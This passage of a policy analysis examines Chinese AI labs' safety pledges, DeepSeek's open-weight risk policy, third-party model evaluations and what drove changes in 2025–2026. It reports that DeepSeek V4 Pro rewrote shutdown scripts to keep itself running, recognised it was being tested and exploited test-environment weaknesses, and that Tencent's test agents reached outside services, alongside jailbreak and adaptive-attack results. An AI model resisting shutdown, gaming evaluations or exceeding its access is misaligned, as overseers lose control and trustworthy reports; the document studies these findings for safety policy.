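CAICT's announcement supports part of each account. The text is plainly a pledge, since it repeats most of the 2024 commitments almost word for word and contains no schedule or list of tasks. But the announcement doesn't name any company that signed it. The institutions named as presenters are all universities, laboratories and think tanks, and disclosure and testing are described as the next steps for CAICT and the signatory companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore very weak evidence about DeepSeek, unless its competitors signed and it refused.

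In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another safety pledge, this one covering AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions that the AI Industry Alliance led this effort too. At the time, security agencies were starting to warn about OpenClaw, an agent that had spread rapidly in China. The pledge fills part of the gap left by the 2025 revision, but Chinese companies were making new promises while the Seoul frameworks were a year overdue.

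### DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, published the first detailed Chinese framework for monitoring and managing severe risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It did not bind any of the companies that release the leading Chinese models.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its frontier risk policy. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul Commitments, but the policy includes much of what the signatories promised. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that people have described it as China's first frontier risk policy tailored to open weights. This description doesn't rule out more general frameworks from other Chinese companies.

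DeepSeek's AI risk policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek Publishes an AI Risk Policy, and Its Strongest Models Face Stricter Review Before Open Release"). A model that can deceive people is less worrying if it shows no tendency to do so. DeepSeek therefore tests for both, and checks whether its safeguards work.

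Approval to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights. When deciding whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek compares the model in each area of risk with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | Ability in one area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
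| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red line marks a level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The policy refers to the categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026)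 ("DeepSeek Publishes an AI Systemic Risk Policy and Sets Red Lines for Open-Sourcing High-Risk Models").

The policy's most useful rule is probably that DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. Downloaded copies run without those filters, so testing with them on would understate the danger. A stricter test would also train away the model's refusals, as a malicious user could, but press accounts of the policy don't mention this step.

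The tiers are relative, which is a weakness because a model's tier can fall even though its capabilities haven't changed. In May 2026, a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been close to the best closed models, so DeepSeek would probably have rated it L3 or a high L2. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the same model would now count as L1 for hacking and would need no red-line analysis for that capability.

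There is a sensible argument for this. Once criminals can download a strong hacking model, a slightly weaker one adds little to what they can do, while defenders may benefit from another model they can run on their own machines. But if several labs reason this way, the least cautious lab sets the standard for the others. That lab could be Moonshot, which is on neither list of signatories.

Because the tiers are relative, the strictest rule also applies only if DeepSeek catches up with the frontier. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier overall. A model that far behind in every area of risk would never reach L3. The policy will hurt DeepSeek most if it catches up, because it might then have to withhold its best model from the public just when publishing it would attract the most attention. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly carry out their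 own safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet had time to build a record under this policy.

The policy falls short of the Seoul text in two other ways. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, so it has a lot of discretion over whether a model has crossed a red line. The reported rules also govern release and don't promise to stop developing a model. Liu notes that OpenAI said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed its next model's initial training from November to January. Seoul's "not to develop" clause covers such decisions. A pause during training also guards against accidents inside the company, which a release rule can't prevent.

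### Who checks

Most of this record comes from the companies themselves, and American companies' pledges have the same problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises to the US government and recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

CAICT is the obvious candidate to verify the Chinese pledge, since it collects the companies' reports and also tests models. In February 2026 it extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. Companies also choose whether to take part, so one that expects to do badly can stay out. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register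 for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicize results. Concordia AI reports that CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so readers can't tell which signatories have kept their word.

DeepSeek came closer to real verification in November 2026. It commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, which chose the tests, ran them and drew the conclusions. DeepSeek had no say over the findings, and it paid a fee fixed beforehand, whatever the outcome. Concordia AI published the report on November 26, a week before DeepSeek published its policy.

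This is good evidence that a leading Chinese lab will accept a public test whose result it doesn't control. Concordia AI is not fully independent of DeepSeek, which paid for the work and uses red-line categories that Concordia AI helped write. The report also assesses one model, not whether DeepSeek follows its own rules.

Open weights make part of that job easier, because any competent laboratory can repeat the tests without filters after a release. If DeepSeek rates a model L1 for biology and others find that it outperforms every open-weight rival, the error will be public, but by then nobody can withdraw the weights. DeepSeek says it will explain in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. It has not committed to releasing the full safety-margin analysis for an L3 model, so outsiders would have to trust the company about the margin for the most dangerous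 releases.

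## How Chinese labs tested and released their models in 2025 and 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers seldom published safety results with their models. That autumn, five of the leading developers took visible precautions with a flagship model by testing it, removing dangerous training data, releasing it in stages or keeping it closed. If the labs already test well, foreigners have less to teach them. But if the safeguards fail once anyone can download a model, much of the harm that engagement is meant to prevent remains.

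### How rare safety reports were

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke uses the figure to show how Chinese companies behaved until recently, so the models were probably Chinese, but Thorbecke doesn't say whether they were, who did the analysis, or what qualified as a safety report.

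The share of recent flagships that came with a safety report could be much higher than 3.6%. The count includes small and specialized models, which labs often release alongside a flagship, and few people would expect a long report for each of them. It also begins in 2021, three years before the Seoul Commitments. Because the count covers almost six years, a recent change in practice would barely affect the share. Five more releases, all with reports, would have raised it only to 36 of 862, or 4.2%.

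DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private. That would fit a press report from three months earlier, based on unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated frontier risks.

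A major state-affiliated Chinese think tank evaluated coding models and found that most did too little to prevent people from using them for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*.

### Tencent's system card for Hy4

Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4, 2026, and published the weights 16 days later. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) lists a safety evaluation card among the accompanying material. The card is 81 pages long, and Thorbecke says Tencent is the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI did the independent testing before Hy4's release, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026).

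Tencent also changed what it taught the model. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out three kinds of material:

- exploit development, which means writing code that uses a flaw to break into a system;
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the finished product;
- penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points.

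Hy4 still learned defensive tasks, including finding software flaws and helping to fix them. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) ("Chinese Tech Giants 'Disarm' AI") adds that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier.

Neither news report gives a score for these tests or says how Hy4 would have performed without the filter. Stan doesn't report whether Alice and Fangcun AI were free to publish results that Tencent disliked. That freedom matters more than the card's 81-page length, because a company could leave out unwelcome findings and still publish a long card.

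The filter may also have come too late. Tencent (2026) reports that it had already published the weights of a preview of Hy4, with the same 770 billion parameters, on August 28. If Tencent trained the preview without the filter, anyone who wants the skills missing from the final Hy4 can start from the preview. The final model is better at long tasks, so the preview isn't a perfect substitute, but Tencent can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

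In the press release for the final version, Tencent singles out cybersecurity and biological safety. It also advertises that Hy4 is entering "the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI. Tencent says that Hy4 has already improved the systems it uses to train smaller models. This sort of work makes people worry about loss of control, and removing hacking manuals from the training data does little to reduce that risk.

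In October, AI agents that Tencent was using to test other companies' models looked for information in Amap, an Alibaba service. According to InternetUA, Tencent found no evidence that the agents had deliberately chosen targets or coordinated, and its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. The company promised tighter control over its agents' internet access. This containment problem was far less serious than OpenAI's in July, but both began during testing, and a system card published at release can only describe such problems afterwards.

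### DeepSeek's commissioned test

The assessment DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI is much more detailed. It compares V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's flagship, with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers ran V4 Pro 0813 with and without external guardrails, which are protections that operate outside a model's weights. They also read the logs for signs of cheating and checked whether the model had seen the test questions in training.

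V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. In hacking, it can help a user find and exploit flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It has extensive knowledge of chemistry but doesn't match the strongest models. Biology is more worrying, because V4 Pro beat human baselines on some tests and may help people work through laboratory problems or interpret DNA sequences. DeepSeek's release tiers depend only on how a model compares with other models, so one that outperforms people in parts of biology could still avoid the stricter review.

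The results on loss of control were mixed. V4 Pro showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts (the programs meant to turn it off) to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them.

Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often recognized that it was taking a test. This could make the model behave better than it would in ordinary use, or lead it to treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The testers also saw some tendency to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though this rarely produced an exact shortcut.

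When testers tried to get around V4 Pro's safeguards and adapted their attempts to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised resistance to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

DeepSeek improved the model substantially between April and August. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, though it still lagged clearly behind them in avoiding persuasion on harmful topics. DeepSeek paid for the publication of these embarrassing findings, which supports Concordia AI's account that DeepSeek had no veto.

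Concordia AI published its results on November 26, about three and a half months after the date in the model's name. Users who downloaded V4 Pro in the meantime had no such report to consult, though DeepSeek may have seen the results earlier. By the time they were published, DeepSeek had also released V4.1-Flash, which the assessment doesn't cover. The company didn't answer the South China Morning Post's questions about the test, Stan reports, so it is unclear whether it will change the model in response.

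### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it reported how much its precautions had reduced the model's hacking ability. The company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from the environments where it practiced tasks, while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

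That comparison isolates the effect of the filter, so it is more informative than a statement that the company filtered its data. The effect looks modest, because although the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor.

A rough calculation puts the loss in months. The odds of success fell from 9.5 to 1 to 4.3 to 1, a factor of 2.2. On the scale CAISI uses for general ability, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, that is a drop of about 140 points. DeepSeek V4 was 460 points below GPT-5.5 and about eight months behind, so 140 points would be worth

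8 × 140/460 ≈ 2.4 months

This assumes that every task is equally hard and that hacking improves at the same pace as general ability. It still suggests that filtering delayed a dangerous skill by a few months but did not remove it.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the two scores when the company announced them. Britain's AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro and found it comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but that test doesn't verify the filter's effect. To verify it, an outside tester would need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason not to publish.

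Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the "absolute" frontier includes closed models, Moonshot can publish a model as good at hacking as the best American one, even if it is far better than any model people could already download. K3.1 Pro seems to have met this standard even though it greatly increased the hacking capability available for download.

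### Z.ai's staged release and Alibaba's closed flagship

Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages, according to Thorbecke. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the staged release on September 10, so Z.ai acted before Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek announced their steps. Thorbecke doesn't say what the reviews tested, who conducted them or what result would have stopped the release.

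A staged release can be useful because, while a model is available only through the developer's own service, the company can watch how people misuse it and fix problems, and software makers get some time to prepare. This assumes that the company would withhold the weights if it found something bad; otherwise, the stages only delay their release. Foreigners could learn more from Z.ai's criteria for moving to the next stage than from the fact that it released the model in stages.

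Alibaba announced new guardrails for Qwen4-Max and kept the model closed. Keeping it closed does the most to preserve its safeguards but is the weakest evidence of concern about safety. Alibaba earns money by selling access to its top models, so it might well have kept this one closed even if it had no worries about misuse. A closed model is also harder for foreigners to examine, because they can test only the version Alibaba serves them, with its filters on.

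| Developer and model | Step taken | Outside check | Main thing still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hy4 | Filtered hacking data; published an 81-page system card | Alice and Fangcun AI, before release | Whether the testers could publish freely |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | Paid for a test covering five areas of risk | Concordia AI, published in November | How DeepSeek will respond |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed hacking data | AISI tested its hacking ability, not the filter | How much the filter really reduced that ability |
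| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security; released weights in stages | None reported | What would have stopped the release |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Added guardrails; kept the weights closed | None reported | How well the guardrails work |

### Results from independent testers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform comes closest to regularly measuring whether Chinese models are getting safer overall, which company announcements can't show. It runs standard tests and simulated attacks on frontier models to assess misuse and loss of control. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

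These findings can both be true, because risk depends on both what a model can do and how often it refuses. For example, a model that can do 10 dangerous tasks and refuses 60% of them would carry out 4. A successor that can do 40 such tasks and refuses 70% would carry out 12, even though it refuses more often.

Part of the August increase may come from a change in method. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and new tests can change an index even when the models stay the same. The platform also covers frontier models in general, so its trends may not be specific to Chinese developers.

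American testers have been harsher on DeepSeek. The research group FAR.AI stress-tested V4 Pro before Concordia AI's assessment and found its built-in safeguards "brittle across high-risk areas", in Stan's summary. The two groups largely agree on this point, which is reassuring because DeepSeek paid only one of them. FAR.AI may have tested the April version, in which case its finding is weaker evidence about the August one.

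The US government's best-known figure on Chinese safeguards, the 94% success rate of common jailbreaks against DeepSeek's models in 2025, is older still. Comparing it with Concordia AI's results wouldn't show a year's progress, because the two measure different things. CAISI counted harmful answers to well-known jailbreaks, while Concordia AI measured how far a score fell when attackers adapted to the model, which is a harder test to pass. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't show progress on safeguards either, because it was about hacking ability.

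The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in summer 2026, before that autumn's changes. The institute's grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so DeepSeek's November assessment and December policy could raise its next grade even if its models became no safer.

A Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for loss-of-control risks. Thorbecke reports that it found the basic building blocks of losing human control already present and measurable, though these are some way short of an actual escape. This result, the stagnation in Concordia AI's index and V4 Pro's behavior with shutdown scripts all suggest that the labs have made less progress on loss of control than on refusing dangerous requests.

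### Whether practice changed or only disclosure

The clearest change was greater disclosure, mainly by DeepSeek and Tencent. In December 2025 DeepSeek published a system card that mentioned no safety tests, and less than a year later it let an outsider publish a model's failures. Tencent went from a preview in August to a long system card with outside evaluations in November. Moonshot published two useful numbers. The public knows that Z.ai and Alibaba took precautions but has little evidence of how well those precautions worked.

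More disclosure doesn't always mean more testing. If DeepSeek was already evaluating frontier risks in 2025, as the unnamed sources said, the change in 2026 was partly that it became more willing to publish the results. Disclosure is still useful in itself, because hospitals and software companies can act on a published weakness, and rival labs can copy a published method.

There is better evidence of a change in conduct at Moonshot and Tencent, because removing data gives up an ability that some customers want, such as security companies that need a model good at penetration testing. Moonshot's test scores suggest that it lost some of this ability, but not much. How much Tencent gave up depends on its filter, and the news reports include no measurement of the filter's effect. ByteDance, which is not among the five, set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's October newsletter.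 That is also a change inside a company, but the department may not have the power to delay a release.

Measured safety has improved in some areas. The best evidence is the comparison between the April and August versions of V4 Pro, because the same testers examined both, but it covers only one developer over four months. The improvement in misuse safeguards early in 2026 came before all five autumn announcements, so they can't have caused it. The rise in the risk indices suggests that dangerous abilities may be growing faster than the safeguards.

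Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, which is not fully independent of DeepSeek. Concordia published unflattering results for DeepSeek, which is a good reason to trust its testing. Still, results from a second Chinese tester that named the models and published its methods would make the evidence much stronger.

### What remains after the weights are public

Most of these safety gains are weaker for models that people download. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often when run without guardrails than when used through a service that had them. A careful hospital or bank running its own copy would probably add guardrails, but a criminal would not.

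Even the results without guardrails may understate the risk of deliberate misuse. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, so its figures describe the model as DeepSeek made it, not a copy retrained to refuse less.

| Safety measure | Example | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails around the model | DeepSeek's guarded service | Lost unless the new operator adds them |
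| Learned refusals | V4 Pro's August version | Remain in unaltered copies; cheap to remove |
| Filtered training data | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 | Remains until someone trains the missing skill back in |
| Staged release | GLM-5.3 | Has bought time; prevents nothing further |
| Closed weights | Qwen4-Max | Does not apply unless the weights leak |

Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard for a model the developer plans to release openly, and it is harder to undo in a large model. Hy4's weights take up about 385 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so retraining it requires a rack of servers. Most amateurs could not do this, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

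Tencent has also made Hy4 easier to modify. The license permits modification, and TechNode notes that the company supplies fine-tuning resources alongside the safety card. Most people will use those resources for ordinary purposes, such as teaching Hy4 a company's terminology. But the card's results come from the model Tencent tested and may no longer hold for a modified copy. Tencent has separately opened a smaller model, Hy4 flash, which more people can run and alter.

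Chinese officials know about the problem. CAICT's 2025 safety report warned that open-source ecosystems make misuse easier. The report's example, according to ChinAI, was KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub and took less than five minutes to install.

Before releasing a model, the labs could test a copy they have retrained to comply with dangerous requests, publish how much their data filters reduce each dangerous skill, and say in advance what result would keep the weights private. These steps would help more than a longer system card. Moonshot has done part of the second, and DeepSeek's policy partly addresses the third.

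## What caused the changes in Chinese practice

Chinese labs took more visible precautions in late 2026 than a year earlier, after foreigners had spent years urging them to. That timing doesn't show that the urging worked. If the labs would have changed anyway, engagement deserves little credit.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks domestic interests determine what each country does about AI safety. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. He expects the most important decisions to be made within each country.

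In this scheme, engagement can still teach each side better ways to test and control models, and show each side what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that leaders without that information will hurry because they will assume their rival is ignoring safety. American officials needn't trust a Chinese official's promise to take a risk seriously, but in a technical conversation they can usually tell whether the official has thought hard about the risk.

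If Sheehan is right, foreigners can help a lab do the safety work it already wants to do well, but they can't make it want to do that work. For example, sharing a testing method only helps a company that intends to test.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, gives some support to this view. Graylin had the impression that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority of their own. If so, a new Chinese rule would change a lab's conduct much faster than foreign advice would. But he also found that regulators cared mainly about politically sensitive content, so compliance alone wouldn't lead a lab to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons.

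Triolo went to the same conference and was more hopeful. He thinks Chinese attitudes to AI safety have changed a lot since the 2025 conference, and he quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both men reported impressions from a few days of conversations, so neither account is strong evidence about what happens inside a lab.

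### Ideas that came from abroad

The best-documented foreign influence is on institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace the origins of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The British and American governments announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, to which Britain had invited China. Some well-connected Chinese experts then wanted China to have one too.

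They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet who signed two of the dialogues' three statements. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit.

A foreign summit provided a model for CnAISDA, and people active in Track II dialogues helped to build it. But as of mid-2025 it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it largely to gain a place in global discussions. Foreign engagement had helped to create an organization that foreigners could work with, which could be useful later but didn't change how any lab tested its models.

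The clearest route by which ideas from international discussions could have reached a leading Chinese lab is probably through Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched after Bletchley. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab also wrote the framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek uses in its December 2026 policy. This explains where DeepSeek found its categories, but not why it decided to publish a policy.

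The effects of Track II dialogue are harder to trace. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security. Brookings says participants could explore new issues before the two governments had settled their positions, and that the talks survived periods of high tension because both sides saw an interest in them. That is plausible, but Brookings is judging its own project. A private conversation could change an adviser's mind without any public sign of it, so the lack of visible results is only weak evidence of failure.

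Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI development should always remain "under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that he was echoing speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier. But China's science ministry had used almost the same phrase in ethical norms it issued in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, and some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s.

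### Pressure from Beijing

Beijing has increasingly signaled to companies that it may regulate severe risks. TC260, China's most influential AI standards body, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as a toolbox, not a new law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open models. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and biological risks. Version 3.0 followed later that month, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

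Chinese institutions haven't all moved in the same direction. AI Safety in China reports that, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely to arise soon. China's first national standards on AI security, from 2025, also addressed current harms, not frontier risks.

Export controls would have more force than a framework. In mid-October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies would have to register some exports in advance while the ministries finish the list.

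According to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television explained that the controls would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app or API. Transferring the technology itself, as labs do when they publish weights, is treated differently. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. A lab that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has a good reason to show officials that its model isn't a hacking tool.

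Concordia AI doesn't expect the controls to end open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may instead sort models into tiers and regulate the riskier ones more strictly.

Legislation is moving more slowly. In 2025, official plans suggested no rush to pass an AI law, according to AI Safety in China. By October 2026, legal experts had written drafts of one. Courts may affect practice sooner. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. A company with a record of careful testing could presumably show more easily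 that it wasn't at fault.

The export controls seem to have started without foreign engagement, though engagement could have influenced these rules. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS notes that the options went as far as barring public release. The Reuters report came more than two months before American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks under the new dialogue.

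### Customers, sanctions and stronger models

Graylin reports that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and chatbots, so overseas demand has become their main source of growth. A foreign bank or ministry may want to see a safety report before signing a contract. This could help explain why Tencent and DeepSeek published so much in November, but it is a less convincing explanation for the removal of hacking data.

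Washington has also threatened Moonshot directly. After the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Chinese companies take such lists seriously, and removing firms from them was the request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai. Moonshot therefore had some reason to look responsible.

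American pressure could also make labs less careful. Several people told Graylin that chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying this because they want the restrictions lifted, but a lab short of chips may well cut testing before it cuts training.

The models' growing abilities are a different sort of cause because they affect practice through people's reactions. Kimi K3's results in hacking tests, for example, could have worried Moonshot's engineers, its customers and Chinese officials all at once. If growing abilities drove the changes, getting closer to the frontier has itself made Chinese labs more careful. Foreigners who engage the labs on safety would then find them more willing to listen, but would have less left to persuade them of.

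### What the official talks produced

| Date and place | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials of both governments | An exchange of views, then no direct government talks on AI safety for two years |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | A first round of talks, and agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and meet again in November |
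| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi, at the APEC summit | By Bessent's account, agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Geneva talks may have contributed to Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists this agreement among the official steps since Bletchley. There were few other results. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

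AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the Beijing agreement of May 2026 as the end of that freeze. Before the September talks, both countries also signed principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

The September agreement was limited. The summit produced no major breakthroughs and China's one-page statement gave few details, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). By November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In early December, there was apparently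 still no public report that the November talks had taken place.

The two governments also describe the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. The omission makes the scope of the agreement uncertain, though it doesn't mean that Xi disagreed.

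None of these results includes a request for companies to test models, publish reports or hold anything back. Trump was also arguing against new rules. Before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that his position hadn't changed by November. These talks therefore seem unlikely to have pushed Chinese labs to do more.

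On November 10, Bessent said the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Talks on that subject could affect what labs do, but Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent had all acted before he spoke.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each possible cause makes different predictions about when companies change, which ones change and what they do.

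| Cause | When companies should act | Which ones should act | What they should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engagement | Soon after contact | Those with the most foreign contact | What foreigners asked for, such as risk thresholds |
| Chinese officials | After a rule, or a hint of one | All those the rule would cover | What the rule covers |
| Foreign customers | As overseas sales grow | Those that sell most abroad | Public reports and certificates |
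| American sanctions | After a threat | Those under threat | What Washington complained about |
| Stronger models | When a model becomes dangerous | Those with the strongest models | Limits on the dangerous ability |

An observation helps identify the cause of a change only if we would expect it under some explanations and not others. Causes can also combine. For example, Chinese officials could want a pledge for their own reasons and take its wording from a foreign text, in which case both their reasons and the text would deserve some credit.

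### The December 2024 pledges

The timing of the Chinese AI Safety Commitments is almost no help in determining whether foreign engagement or domestic policy led to them. Companies signed them seven months after the Seoul summit and seven weeks before the Paris one, as we would expect if foreign engagement had played a role. But they also signed five months after the Communist Party leadership set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, and 15 weeks after TC260 released its first framework. CAICT had released the first results of its own safety benchmark in April 2024, so its interest in AI safety predates the Seoul summit.

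The list of signatories suggests that Chinese officials prompted the changes. Only one Chinese company signed the Seoul Commitments in May, although the organizers had approached others, whereas 17 signed in December when a Chinese body asked them to. The comparison is imperfect because the December text required less and companies had had seven more months to consider signing.

The wording suggests foreign influence, as Singer argues, but some overlap with the Seoul text would be likely anyway because almost any list of good practice includes testing and transparency. CAICT's follow-up is better evidence because it refers to American companies' safety frameworks, which shows that someone there was reading foreign documents.

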